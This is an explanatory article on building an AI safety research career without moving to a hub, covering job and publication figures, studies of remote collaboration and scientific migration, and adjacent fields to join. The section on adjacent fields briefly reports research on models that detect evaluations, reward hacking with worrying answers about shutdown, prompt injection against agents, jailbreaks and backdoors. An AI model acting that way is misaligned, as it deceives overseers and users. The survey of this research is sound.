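# Building an AI safety research career without moving to a research hub

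## Where AI safety research is done, and who is left outside

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Most of it is technical. Some researchers test what a new model can do before a company releases it. Others work on interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks that produce a model's answers. Others try to make models resist users who try to trick them. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. Safety research is usually contrasted with capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a more useful product.

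AI safety is a young, small field, and most of its employers are in a handful of cities. Many people who could do the work live elsewhere and cannot move. Their chances of building a research career at home depend first on where the work is done, which varies a good deal with what counts as AI safety.

### Who employs researchers, and who pays

AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all hire AI safety researchers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions, based on AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. Six large AI companies account for 645 of the postings, including 253 from Anthropic. Nonprofits account for 440, public bodies for 386, including 215 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and universities and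 colleges for 229. Over half of the postings were not categorised, because the sorting rules were simple and left out many small organisations.

Many of these postings are not for research jobs. The board tags research as a main skill in 86% of the university postings but only 37% of those from AI companies, where information security comes up more often.

The companies pay their safety staff out of revenue and investors' money, and governments fund their own institutes. Nonprofits rely largely on philanthropy, notably from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, it gave more than $100 million to one think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some of the money reaches researchers through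 intermediaries. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), one of these, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some individuals.

### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. For the newer figure, the author searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

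The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic who works on technical safety, commenting on the post, objected that it misses university researchers who do the same work without calling it AI safety, and the author agreed. The count also includes too much. A member of one Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed from that centre belonged on the list, and an early version of the list contains one organisation twice.

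Newer figures cover only parts of the field. For Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people in full-time safety work among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 estimate was 85 technical safety workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work, which included security staff and people on temporary fellowships, probably explains most of the difference. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said its figure was too low, though none of them offered another.

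In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, tried to list every AI safety organisation with its headcount and spending. The contractor's account, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, does not give the totals, which MATS was expected to publish in a report later in the year. It does explain that counting is hard because some people are listed at several organisations, contractors may not be listed at any, and some charities work on several world problems at once. Non-Trivial, for example, which supports young researchers, gives AI perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort.

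### Where the jobs are

A hub is a city where many AI safety organisations and researchers work, such as San Francisco, Berkeley or London. In 2023, a participant in a forum discussion about remote work counted the AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 112 roles, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

The same board's 2026 list counts employers rather than roles, so comparing the two sets of numbers can't show a trend. 80,000 Hours lists 47 entries under "AI safety & policy". Most are single organisations, and many have more than one region tag. The US West Coast appears on 23 entries, the US East Coast on 16, the UK on 11 and the rest of Europe on 7. None has a tag for Asia, Africa or Latin America, and 37 of the 47 are tagged with the United States or the UK. The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of vacancies,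 because Anthropic, with dozens of open posts, counts the same as a charity with two. However, the large companies' posts are in the hubs, since Anthropic and OpenAI have only the West Coast tag and Google DeepMind has only the UK tag.

Seventeen entries are tagged "Remote, Global", but twelve of them also name the US or the UK, and the tag does not show how many of an employer's posts are open to remote staff. For an example of the terms, though not for a research job, 80,000 Hours advertised a recruiting post on its own team in 2026. It preferred candidates in London, the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, but accepted remote candidates whose working day overlapped by a few hours with British or American time. The salary was £84,000–109,000 in London and £72,000–94,000 for remote staff outside the United States.

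### Where the articles come from

Published articles give a different map. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the Georgetown think tank, counts English-language articles on AI safety and credits an article to a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. An article by authors in Delhi and Stanford therefore counts for both India and the United States. These are its figures for 2019–2024:

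| Country | Articles | Share of all | Growth | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |

The United States still leads, but with about a fifth of the articles. India, which doesn't appear among the job board's AI safety entries, produced almost as many as the UK, though its growth of 1,481% implies that it started with very few. The institutions are also more geographically scattered than the employers on the board. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh comes first with 646 articles, ahead of Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Georgia Tech in Atlanta (358) and the Technical University of Munich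 (340) are both in the top ten.

The main reason for the difference is the definition. Semafor reported that, for an earlier edition, the Observatory defined AI safety broadly, looking beyond threats to humanity's survival and including any article that experts in the subject would consider highly relevant to it. The 80,000 Hours job board is narrower. According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, it tries to list only roles that can contribute to a career aimed at reducing the largest risks from AI. Its editors find these judgements difficult, and suspect that they are most aware of nonprofit jobs because they work closely with other nonprofits.

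The definitions differ widely. If 11,829 articles make up 21% of the total, the Observatory's set holds about 56,000, or more than 9,000 a year, which is too many for the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate to have written. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most articles, with 93. An engineer there who publishes on how a driving system performs in fog may well add to Germany's 5%, but that job would be very unlikely to appear on the 80,000 Hours board.

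The article count misses work that stays inside the large AI companies, which are mostly in the hubs. Not all safety research ends in a public paper, as Semafor pointed out, and OpenAI did not show up as a major contributor in the earlier edition.

Much of the work that the Observatory counts and the job board omits comes from adjacent groups, which are university or company teams that do not work on alignment but whose methods or problems carry over to it. For somebody who wants to stay at home, the number of local options lies roughly between the job board's count and the Observatory's article count. The board misses nearby teams where a person could learn relevant skills. The article count includes many teams whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk, and a published article does not show that a team is hiring.

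American articles average 48.1 citations and Indian ones 13. Part of this gap must come from age, because Indian output has grown so fast that most of its articles are recent and have had little time to gather citations. The gap still suggests that a researcher in India will find it harder to get noticed. Distance from the hubs does not necessarily mean fewer citations, since Australia's average is higher than that of the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory also has a table for a much smaller set of articles with far more citations each, apparently the most cited ones. In that set, the American share rises to 30%, the Indian share falls to 2%, and Singapore, which is not among the ten largest producers overall, comes seventh.

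### Who is left outside

Many people stay where they are for reasons that have little to do with how good they are at research. Some cannot get a visa. Only 12 of the 47 entries on 80,000 Hours' 2026 list are tagged for visa sponsorship, and immigration rules add their own limits. Others cannot afford the high rents in San Francisco or London, which they would often have to pay before their first salary and sometimes for a fixed-term programme with no job at the end. People in mid-career may have a partner with a job, children at school, a mortgage or parents who need care, so they cannot move as easily as a new graduate can. Health and language keep some people at home, and others do not want to live in those cities.

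Beginners face a further barrier wherever they live. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, most of them for people with one to nine years of experience. It found few entry-level roles, and it advises newcomers to build career capital first, meaning the skills, publications, references, contacts, credentials and savings that make later jobs attainable. A beginner in Berkeley can look for it at a nearby AI safety organisation, while one in Munich or Bangalore will more likely have to look in a group in a related field.

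In many low- and middle-income countries (those the World Bank classes below "high-income"), even the adjacent group may be missing or badly equipped. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes universities that have begun to teach AI but lack advanced computing resources, current curricula and specialised staff. Many of the leading degree programmes are in the United States and the UK, and many teach in English. Technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources, so talented people leave, and each departure weakens the place for those who remain. But the same chapter reports that Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo and Lagos are among the cities emerging as centres of AI work in general, though not of AI safety.

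## What researchers gain by working in a hub

People who move to a hub hope to learn things nobody has written down, get quick comments on half-formed ideas, find mentors, and meet the people who recommend and hire researchers. Distance weakens all of these benefits but removes few completely. The clearest exception is access to jobs whose employers want staff in the office. The size of the loss in AI safety is harder to establish because the best measurements come from mathematics and science in general. They suggest that a trained scientist in another rich country publishes about as much as one in the United States, while one in a poor country publishes far less.

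### Unwritten knowledge and quick feedback

Papers mostly report what worked. The members of a research group also know which experiments failed, which published results they privately doubt, and which questions they have given up on. Someone at the next desk overhears much of this. A remote colleague can still ask, but has to know that there is something to ask about.

Researchers can also get feedback from a distance, but it takes longer. California is nine hours behind Munich, so a question sent from Munich at noon gets an answer that evening, and the researcher acts on it the next day. A colleague down the corridor can answer in five minutes. One exchange a day may be enough for running a well-specified experiment, but it is a serious handicap when a researcher is still working out what experiment to run.

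People in the field disagree about whether the benefits of working in a hub justify hiring only people who will move. In a 2023 online exchange, one participant argued that if alignment is as important as its researchers believe, their organisations should be more willing to hire people who can't or won't relocate. The participant added that remote work had never been easier, and that willingness to move seemed too weakly related to ability to be a reason for ruling anyone out.

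A member of the team that runs LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post their work, disagreed. This person had also looked for remote alignment work, found nothing suitable, and then changed their mind. Remote work had gone well in their previous job at a technology company, which planned by the quarter and divided its projects so that location rarely mattered. The LessWrong team had about three people. If all they did was develop features the way a mature technology company does, they might lose "only" 30–40% of their performance by working remotely. But they spent much of their time reasoning backwards from the goal of solving alignment to what they should do next, and they sometimes changed plans at short notice. The member thought that this kind of work benefited far more from having everybody in one place, and that the same would be true of most alignment organisations,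 which are small, short of managers, and working in a field that has not yet settled on its basic methods.

The 30–40% figure is one person's guess about one very small team. The same person found that remote work made little difference at the technology company, so the guess may apply more to small teams without fixed plans than to product development in general.

Remote work can hurt a team a lot even if willingness to relocate is a bad test of ability. An employer's choice depends on whether the best candidate who cannot move is enough better than the best one who can to make up for the loss. If working remotely reduces a researcher's output by 30%, they would have to be about 1.4 times as productive as the local candidate if they both worked in person to produce as much remotely. With a 40% loss, they would have to be nearly 1.7 times as productive. The time that colleagues spend on coordination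 would raise these figures further. Differences of that size between researchers are plausible, but an employer can't easily spot them in an application, particularly from a beginner.

### Teams in one city and teams further apart

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams whose members worked in two or more, using 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020.

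They gave each paper and patent a disruption score based on how later work cites it. Citing a paper without any of its references suggests that the paper has replaced them, while citing it along with them suggests that it builds on them. The score is the share of later papers that do the first minus the share that do the second. If 50 out of 100 later papers cite only the paper, 30 cite it with its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

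Scores run from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. Lin and colleagues treated any score above zero as disruptive, and found these shares of disruptive work:

| | Teams in one city | Distant teams |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, raw figures | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, raw figures | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% |

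In the raw figures, distant teams are those whose members are more than 600 km apart. The controls cover field, period, team size, career age, the diversity of the team's knowledge, the strength of its members' ties and lasting differences between individual authors. With these controls, the gap for papers shrinks from six percentage points to less than one, a relative loss of about 4%. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences in the people and projects.

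To see what happens inside teams, Lin and colleagues also collected authors' statements of who did what for 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the same scientist switched from a team based in one city to a remote team, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, and of helping to write the paper from 60% to 49%. The chance of performing experiments hardly changed, at 42% and 43%. Remote teams' papers did receive more citations in their first five years, and the average rose with distance. Remote teams seem to do useful work that other researchers notice, but more often on existing ideas.

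These results point in the same direction as the LessWrong member's argument. They cannot confirm or refute the 30–40% guess, because a 4% lower chance of a positive disruption score is not the same as 4% less output.

The disruption score also has weaknesses. It measures whether a paper displaces earlier work, which an important paper need not do. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%, though few would call it a minor contribution. Zero is a low bar for a "breakthrough" if more than a quarter of the papers by single-city teams clear it. The score also depends on the length of the reference list, because a paper with many references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them as well. If remote teams write longer reference lists, their scores will fall for that reason alone, and the controls that Lin and colleagues name do not include the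 number of references. Gaps in the citation database can have the opposite effect, making a paper look disruptive when its references are missing. The pattern did hold when Lin and colleagues used another measure, which looked for papers that introduced new scientific concepts and patents that introduced new technology codes.

The definition of a remote team matters more than any of these problems for somebody deciding where to live. A team whose members all work in Munich counts as a single-city team, while a collaboration between London and San Francisco counts as remote. Lin and colleagues' results therefore favour working near one's collaborators, wherever they are, and don't support moving to a hub and then collaborating with people in another one.

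### Mathematicians who moved and those who stayed

Moving to a country with stronger institutions could help a researcher even if teams work equally well at a distance. This is difficult to test because people who move may have been more able to begin with. Scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, partly solve this problem. Participants from over 100 countries attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points, so their talent can be compared before their careers begin.

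In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among participants with the same score, those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics.

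These figures group medalists by the country they came from, so one who represented a poor country and then spent a whole career at an American university counts under the poor country. The gap also includes people who left mathematics for better-paid work. Agarwal and Gaule could not identify the cause of the gap. Weaker universities and lack of money are likely candidates, but so are differences in why students enter the competition and how hard they train for it.

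*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) studied migration among about 2,200 medalists from the same years, comparing people with the same score, country of origin and year of competition. It found that migrants to the United States were four to six times as productive, but the published summaries differ on the comparison group. The group is migrants to other countries in the abstracts of both the 2021 paper and the final version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023). In an article by members of the team for the IMF, it is people who stayed in their home country.

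The regression table in the 2021 paper shows that the IMF article is correct. Migrants to the United States had about 5.2 times as many citation-weighted publications as people who stayed, or 4.2 times more, which is where the "four" comes from. Migrants to the UK had about 2.8 times as many as those who stayed, and migrants to other countries about 3.2 times as many. Moving to the United States rather than elsewhere was therefore associated with less than twice as many citation-weighted publications. The "six" refers to invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which only 0.8% of those who stayed received. Migrants to the United States were about five percentage points more likely to receive one than those who stayed, while migrants to the UK and other countries were not clearly more likely to.

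Even the comparison with people who stayed is shaky. Agarwal and colleagues could find the current job and location of only 55% of the medalists, and assumed the rest still lived in their home country. Successful mathematicians are easy to find online, so the missing medalists probably published little. Counting them as having stayed would lower the average for people who stayed and make migration look more beneficial than it is.

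A later and more thorough internet search found the current occupation of 84% of 2,785 medalists from 1986–2005. It confirmed that academics from richer countries had more publications and citations, but it found much more migration: 46% of the medalists with a known location lived abroad, including 62% of those from the low-income group. It also found that medalists from middle-income countries were the most likely to become academic mathematicians, whereas Agarwal and Gaule had found a disadvantage for lower-middle-income countries. The later figures are simple averages, not adjusted for Olympiad scores, and they too are more likely to include successful people, who are easier to find online.

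### The selection effect

A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what happened to them there. If the most promising mathematicians get American offers, they will publish more than those who stay at home, even if moving doesn't help them. Grogger and Hanson (2011) studied this in *Attracting Talent*, looking at foreign students who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States. According to the International Growth Centre's *High skilled and low skilled emigration from low income countries*, those who remained in the country afterwards were stronger on the characteristics the data recorded.

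Controlling for Olympiad scores removes some of this effect, but not differences that emerge later, such as how much somebody enjoys research at 25. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that migrants may differ from non-migrants in talent or motivation.

However, who moves also depends on money, not just ability. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey of 610 Olympiad participants, 66% of those from developing countries wanted to study in the United States as undergraduates, but only 25% did so. Among participants from developing countries, 57% said tuition or living costs were a very important reason they had not applied there. Only 11–15% of participants said the same of the immigration climate. This supports the view that relocation is a poor test of ability, because many excellent students stay at home for lack of money.

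### Scientists who had to leave the United States

To separate the effect of a place from the quality of the people who choose it, researchers need to study people who did not entirely choose their location. *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2008) studies such a group, foreign students on Fulbright exchange scholarships. Their visa requires them to spend at least two years outside the United States after they finish, and exemptions are rare.

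Kahn and MacGarvie identified 223 Fulbright scholars who had earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities. They paired each one with another foreign student from the same programme who, unlike them, was free to stay, choosing one with the same adviser where possible. The Fulbright scholars spent 78% of the following years outside the United States, compared with 33% for the others. Kahn and MacGarvie used this difference to estimate the effect of location, after controlling for field, the rank of the doctoral programme and publications during graduate school.

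The loss depended heavily on national income. In a country at the middle of the sample's income range, scientists published an estimated 57% fewer articles than they would have in the United States, and 80% fewer in the most prestigious journals. At the 90th percentile of income, the estimated loss was 8% and could easily have been due to chance. The abstract of the published version, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), also reports a large loss in low-income countries and none in high-income ones.

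The change with income is easier to see in a simpler comparison from a later, slightly larger sample of 249 pairs. In their slides *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (2013), Kahn and MacGarvie compared scholars who were under the return rule with those who were not, wherever either group ended up living. Turned into percentages, the gaps between Fulbright scholars and their counterparts are:

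| Income of home country | All articles | First-author articles | Last-author articles | Articles in prestigious journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −39% | −40% | −56% | −41% |
| 50th percentile | −29% | −25% | −44% | −36% |
| 75th percentile | −16% | −2% | −16% | −30% |
| 90th percentile | −5% | +19% | +23% | −27% |

None of the gaps in the bottom two rows is statistically significant, but that doesn't show there is no loss. The figures for prestigious journals are still about 30% lower in the richer countries, and a sample of this size could miss a real effect.

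The method has other problems. In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (2012), Kahn and MacGarvie warn that Fulbright scholars are not a random sample of foreign students, because committees in their home countries choose them. The scholars had published slightly less than their counterparts before graduating, though the difference was not significant. If they were weaker researchers, the true loss in poorer countries is smaller than the estimate. Kahn and MacGarvie expected the estimated loss to shrink when they corrected for selection, but for most measures it grew, which they called perplexing. They therefore advise caution about the exact size of the losses.

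The losses were largest among scientists whose backgrounds suggested they would otherwise have stayed in the United States. Someone who goes home willingly, perhaps for a good post, may therefore lose less than someone forced to leave by a visa rule. Kahn and MacGarvie measured what scientists lost by leaving after an American doctorate, which had already given them training and contacts. Someone who has never worked in a strong research centre could be worse off than they were.

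### Mentors, referrals and hiring

A mentor helps a beginner choose a question, recognise a dead end and judge when a result is good enough to publish. Distance makes it harder to start such a relationship but seems to harm an existing one less. In Kahn and MacGarvie's 2008 sample, scientists outside the United States wrote as large a share of their papers with their former advisers as those who had stayed. But the share they wrote with a co-author at another American institution was about 26 percentage points lower; the average across the sample was 49%. The gap appeared in rich countries as well as poor ones.

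A remote mentor may also offer a narrower apprenticeship. Lin and colleagues found that two co-authors in the same city had a 34% chance of having conceived the research together, almost regardless of the difference in their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for co-authors with similar citation counts, but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. This may be partly because single-city teams include more students working with their own supervisors. But it is also consistent with the worry that senior researchers give distant juniors tasks and keep the choice of question for themselves. Someone joining a remote mentored project (a supervised research project of fixed length) could reasonably ask how much say they will have in its design.

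Referrals depend on mentors and colleagues who have seen a person's work. In a hub, a researcher can become known through talks, shared offices and lunch. Elsewhere, someone usually has to work with a researcher or read their writing before recommending them. Distance therefore weakens referrals most for people with no publications or joint projects, who also need them most.

Researchers can nevertheless keep working with existing contacts after leaving a hub. Kahn and MacGarvie's 2013 slides show that Fulbright scholars published nearly twice as many articles with coauthors in both their home country and the United States as their counterparts did. Citations again depended on the home country's income. American scientists cited Fulbright scholars from poorer countries 36% less than their counterparts, but there was no significant gap for scholars from richer countries.

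Distance can rule out a job entirely, even for someone with a good reference, if the employer requires staff in the office and will not sponsor a visa. A remote post avoids this, though time zones may still rule out applicants in much of Asia. Leading a team may also be harder from a distance. In many sciences, the last author of a paper won the funding and supervised the work. In the 2008 analysis, scientists outside the United States were less often last authors, even in rich countries, though the evidence for those countries was weak. Kahn and MacGarvie took this as a sign that money for large laboratories is easier to get in the United States.

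### How far the results apply to AI safety

The Olympiad and Fulbright studies compare countries, not cities. They put a chemist at a state university in Ohio in the same group as one in Berkeley, and most of the Fulbright scholars' universities were large public ones. The results are therefore more useful for comparing Lagos with the United States than Munich with San Francisco. They show that a German or Canadian researcher can have a good scientific career at home, but not how much that researcher would gain from working among alignment researchers.

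That gain could be larger in AI safety than in mathematics. Almost every large university has mathematicians, while the whole AI safety field had about 1,100 people by the 2025 estimate, many of them in a few cities. A young mathematician in Toronto can find a supervisor in the right subfield nearby, but an alignment researcher there has far fewer people to choose from. Some safety work also requires access to unreleased company models, which outsiders may be unable to get wherever they live. The companies do not publish all of their research either, so a person reading papers in another country misses some results.

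Other features of AI research make distance less of a disadvantage than in the sciences these studies cover. A biologist who leaves a well-funded laboratory loses its equipment, but an AI researcher can rent computing power over the internet, share code immediately and read new papers the day they go online. In Kahn and MacGarvie's 2008 sample, scientists abroad cited literature that was typically 1.2 years older, and the delay was longest in the poorest countries. Slow access to new work should be a smaller problem in AI, where so much research is posted online. Most of the papers Lin and colleagues studied also predate routine video calls. The cost of computing remains an obstacle, however, so national income probably still matters. A researcher in Nairobi with a foreign grant that covers a salary and computing may lose much less than the average for low-income countries suggests.

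How much a hub helps also depends on the kind of work. Testing a published method on another model, or building a dataset to an agreed design, resembles the technical tasks that remote teams handled well, so a person outside the hubs can do a good deal of it with distant collaborators. For deciding which alignment problem to attack, which resembles the work that remote teams shared less often, it will help to have somebody nearby to think with, even if that person works in another field.

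## Joining a nearby AI group whose work borders on safety

A nearby group in an adjacent field can give a beginner colleagues to talk to every day, a supervisor who has finished research projects before, a reference and often a salary. The steps are to find the groups within reach, judge them, get into one, and choose projects there that will be useful in safety research. How well this works depends partly on the field, because some fields cover nearly the same problems as alignment research, while in others a beginner learns little beyond how to do research.

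### Which fields carry over

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a lot of relevant academic work isn't labelled as safety research, including work on interpretability, adversarial examples and backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training). The last column of this table is a judgement about how much each field's methods and the systems it studies overlap with those of alignment research.

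| Adjacent field | Alignment problem it bears on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Users who talk a model out of its safety training | Close |
| Interpretability | Finding out what a model computes before it answers | Close |
| Language-model evaluation | Measuring dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | Close |
| Computer security | Attackers who take over AI agents, and agents that exceed their permissions | Close if the group studies AI systems |
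| Uncertainty estimation | Knowing when not to trust an answer | Partial |
| Reinforcement learning | Models that earn rewards by cheating | Partial |
| Game theory | Cooperation and conflict between AI agents | Partial |
| Formal verification | Proving that a system stays within limits | Mostly general skill |

Researchers in adversarial robustness look for inputs that make a model fail. The classic example is a photograph with a few altered pixels, but today the input is often a prompt that gets a chatbot to violate its safety rules. The search methods are similar enough that someone who has attacked image classifiers doesn't have to start over with language models. Yong, a Malaysian researcher who first worked on languages with little training data, published a paper in 2025 on how adversarial attacks transfer between languages.

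Interpretability transfers most directly when a group studies language models. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people may be able to recognise. Researchers then have to check whether the features mean anything. CE-Bench, a 2025 paper in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, does this with pairs of contrasting stories. Most automated tests use an outside language model as the judge, an expense CE-Bench avoids.

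A group that builds benchmarks for translation or medicine already knows how to sample questions and check graders. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) used these skills to test whether models could tell if a transcript came from a test or from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The best models did much better than chance. A model's safety results are misleading if it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

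Computer security researchers usually assume that an intelligent opponent will look for the weakest point, which is also a good assumption about a capable AI system. Some now study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to test defences against it, with 97 ordinary office and household tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker tries to hijack the agent.

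Uncertainty estimation overlaps less with safety. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model answers the same question several times and the answers are grouped by meaning. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give 0, while five for Paris and five for Lyon give 1, a sign that the model is guessing. The method cannot catch a model that gives the same false answer every time, which a deceptive model might do.

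Many alignment problems come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because the model can find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating. Some of the models, notably GPT-4.1, then gave worrying answers on unrelated subjects such as being shut down. Most reinforcement learning groups, however, want higher scores from their systems, so a beginner who joins one could spend years on capabilities research.

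Game theory is relevant to how AI agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that players who can observe how alike they are may cooperate even in a single round. Much of the rest of game theory concerns markets and auctions, and only its mathematics carries over to AI safety.

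Formal verification means proving that a program cannot break a stated rule. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending it to powerful AI systems. Their scheme needs a model of the world, a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will produce only those outcomes. Such a statement is very hard to write for most harms a language model could cause, and existing tools work only on much smaller networks. For now, a researcher who joins a verification group will mainly learn mathematical rigor.

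### Finding groups and judging them

Job boards miss most of these groups. A better way to find them is to search the recent proceedings of machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML for authors at universities and companies within travelling distance, using the eight fields as search terms. Mathematics, statistics and electrical engineering departments are worth including. Public events also provide names. UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance* (2026) announced a webinar for August 2026, hosted by the centre, which is part of the University of the Philippines. The centre may not have a safety job open, but the announcement gives someone in Manila a group to contact.

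A prospective supervisor's publications from the last three years matter more than the career total. Regular papers at the main conferences are a good sign, particularly if students are the first authors. Fame is a weaker sign. 80,000 Hours recommends somebody who supervises well and has time, who need not be the best-known professor.

**Freedom to choose topics.** A grant may commit a group to a fixed product, which leaves students little say in what they work on. The easiest way to check is to ask the group's last few students whether they or their supervisor came up with their projects. A reasonable compromise is for the group to assign a student's first project and let the student choose the second, since beginners rarely have a good research question.

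**Computing resources.** It helps to know how many graphics cards the group has, how long students wait for them, and whether it pays for access to commercial models. Access to one good card is enough for a surprising amount of work.

**Co-authors abroad.** A supervisor who already works with researchers abroad can partly make up for the loss of American co-authors that Kahn and MacGarvie found. Joint papers from the past two years are better evidence of such collaboration than a page of partner logos, especially if students are among the authors.

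**Where former students went** is the closest thing to a result, but there is a selection effect, because a famous department admits students who would have done well elsewhere. The group's website may also omit people who dropped out. Current and former students can address both problems if asked frank questions.

Company teams are harder to judge because many publish nothing. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, told Brian Tan, a co-founder of the effective altruism group EA Philippines, that relevance to safety is hard to gauge and does not always matter much for career capital. Carey suggested asking instead whether the job includes research and whether the team publishes papers.

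A beginner who has to choose between a better supervisor and a more relevant topic should usually choose the supervisor. Experimental habits carry over to a new subject, and it is easier to read about alignment in the evenings than to learn alone how to run a research project. The topic matters more years later, when researchers gain less from unrelated work.

### Getting in

Professors receive many emails from strangers, so 80,000 Hours suggests getting an introduction from a teacher, or sending a message that mentions the group's papers and the applicant's own code. Doctoral students and postdocs reply more often and can supervise a small first project. But a professor eventually has to get to know the applicant, because doctoral programmes want references from professors.

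Reproducing one of the group's own papers is probably the most convincing thing an outsider can offer, since the group can check the result immediately. It also tests the outsider's ability. Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably interview a research engineer who shares its interests and can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. At ten hours a week, 300 hours takes about seven months, so it is wise to ask the group which paper to reproduce before starting.

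A strong doctoral programme expects more. For a top-20 programme in machine learning, 80,000 Hours suggests something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. An applicant may need a year or two as a research assistant to get these.

### A degree, an assistantship or a job

The figures for time in this table are typical rather than exact, and pay varies too much between countries for a single number.

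| Option | Time | Pay | Career capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 1–2 years | Usually none; fees in many countries | A credential and perhaps a first paper |
| Doctorate | 3–4 years in much of Europe, 4–6 in the United States | A stipend or modest salary | First-author papers, references, practice in setting a research direction |
| Research assistantship | 1–2 years | A junior university salary | A strong reference and often a paper, usually on somebody else's idea |
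| Industry job | Open-ended | The highest of the four | Engineering skill and savings; papers only if the team publishes |

A master's degree needs the most checking beforehand, because most machine learning programs prepare students for industry. Someone who wants a research career is better served by one with a long thesis. An assistantship gives a similar introduction to research and pays for itself, though places are scarce.

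An industry job is the safest choice for anyone with debts or a family to support, and a good team will teach engineering faster than a university can. But the salary can make it hard to leave for a PhD. Gleave points out in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that a new graduate feels richer on a doctoral stipend, while an engineer takes a massive pay cut. He advises engineers who may go back to study to budget strictly.

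### For and against a doctorate

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends a doctorate for people who want to become research leads, who generate ideas, choose between them and decide how to respond to the results. He does not think most people in AI safety need one. He argues that testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell in a meeting whether it is promising. A student who brings an idea every week therefore gets far more practice at judging ideas than someone who works alone. A doctorate also provides three to five years of funding, and a student with a relaxed supervisor can study almost anything.

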